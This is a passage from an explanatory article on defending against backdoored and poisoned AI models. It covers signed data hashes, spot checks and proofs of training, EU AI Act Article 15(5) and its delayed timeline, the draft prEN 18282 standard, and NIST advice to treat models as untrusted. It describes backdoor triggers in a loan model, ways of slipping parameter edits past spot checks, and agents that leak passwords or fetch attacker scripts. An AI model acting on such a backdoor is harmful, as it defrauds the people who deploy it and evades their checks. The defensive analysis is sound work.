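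Sharif proposes a stronger commitment to the training data in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The supplier hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes the results, and repeats this until one hash remains, then signs it. With a million documents, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular document is in the set, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Like any hash of a dataset, the signed hash doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model on those documents.

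CoSAI also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The supplier of the poisoned loan network could truthfully sign a claim that the network gets 89.7% of ordinary applications right.

Provenance records are less established for models than signatures are. CoSAI wrote in September 2025 that future releases of OpenSSF's signing software would support signed provenance. Sigstore also described trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

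### Proving that the data and code produced the parameters

The most direct way to verify a training record is to repeat the training. This requires the data, the code, the starting parameters and the random numbers, and few suppliers would hand over all of these. It also costs about as much as the original run, which few buyers of a large language model could afford.

Spot checks take less computation than repeating the whole training run. The supplier saves the parameters at 1,000 points during training and commits to their hashes. The buyer or an auditor then picks 20 of the intervals at random and repeats them, which takes about 2% of the computation. If the supplier cheated in 100 intervals, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If it cheated in only one, the chance of missing it is 98%. A supplier who edits the parameters directly, as in the rank-one edits described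 earlier, needs only one interval.

A checker must also tolerate small differences, because GPUs don't always round the same way. Changes within that tolerance would pass, so a supplier could try to build up a backdoor from them over many intervals.

A cryptographic proof of training lets a buyer check how a model was trained without repeating any of the training. The supplier's computer produces a proof that a given program, run on given data, led to given parameters. The buyer can check the proof quickly, and some versions keep the data secret, but producing it takes many times more computation than the training itself. Neither spot checks nor cryptographic proofs appear to be in routine use for released models.

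A proof of training has to cover the random numbers used in training. Otherwise the supplier could plant the backdoor that Goldwasser's group built by tampering with those numbers alone. Even a perfect proof would not reveal that 250 of the training documents were poisoned, because it would only show that the supplier trained on them.

### The EU AI Act

Nolte and colleagues list credit assessment as an example of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so the bank's loan program would be high-risk. If the bank develops the program and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider and must comply with Article 15(5).

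Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for model poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe any particular measure, such as checking signatures.

According to Nolte and colleagues, what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some acceptable risk may remain. They also read the article as requiring a separate assessment of each component. On that reading, the bank would have to assess the pretrained model it started from as well as show that its finished program is accurate. Since no known test rules out a backdoor, the bank could hardly be expected to prove the model has none.

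Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas other EU cybersecurity laws also require organisational measures. It is therefore unclear whether the article requires a provider to vet its suppliers or restrict which employees can change a parameter file. A bank that only uses another company's system must instead take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

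Article 15(5) does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

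One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

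The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC released in May 2026 and plans to publish in January 2027. Under the draft, the provider identifies the system's vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures and documents them. For model poisoning, the draft has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and limiting the impact, and it includes a clause on testing resistance to poisoning.

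The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but it defines attacks in which malicious code runs when someone loads a model, as with pickle files. It doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. How strict the draft is in practice will therefore depend partly on which justifications regulators accept.

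### Treating the model as untrusted

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is guidance with no legal force. Its authors include staff of the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. It recommends extending ordinary supply-chain practices to AI, for example by keeping provenance information for models and data. Citing principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it also advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the harm an attacker could do through the model's outputs.

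In the bank's case, a separate program could limit the network to approving 50 loans a day automatically, each for no more than $2,000. A person would decide on the rest, including any application for $7,013. An attacker could then obtain at most $100,000 a day through automatic approvals, even if the bank didn't know the trigger or how the attacker had planted the backdoor. However, the bank would have to employ more staff, and honest customers would wait longer for larger loans.

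Similar limits could stop several of the attacks on agents described earlier. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses can't download a script from an attacker's server, and one that has no access to passwords can't send them to anyone. The limits have to be in software that the model can't change.

Some harm remains possible because the model must be able to do its job. An attacker whose trigger was a loan of $1,913 would stay within the bank's limit and could collect up to 50 such loans a day until somebody noticed the defaults. A coding model needs permission to write code, so a backdoor can still put vulnerabilities in that code, though reviewing and testing all of it would catch some of them. A model that only answers questions can still give a false answer to someone who has no way to check it.
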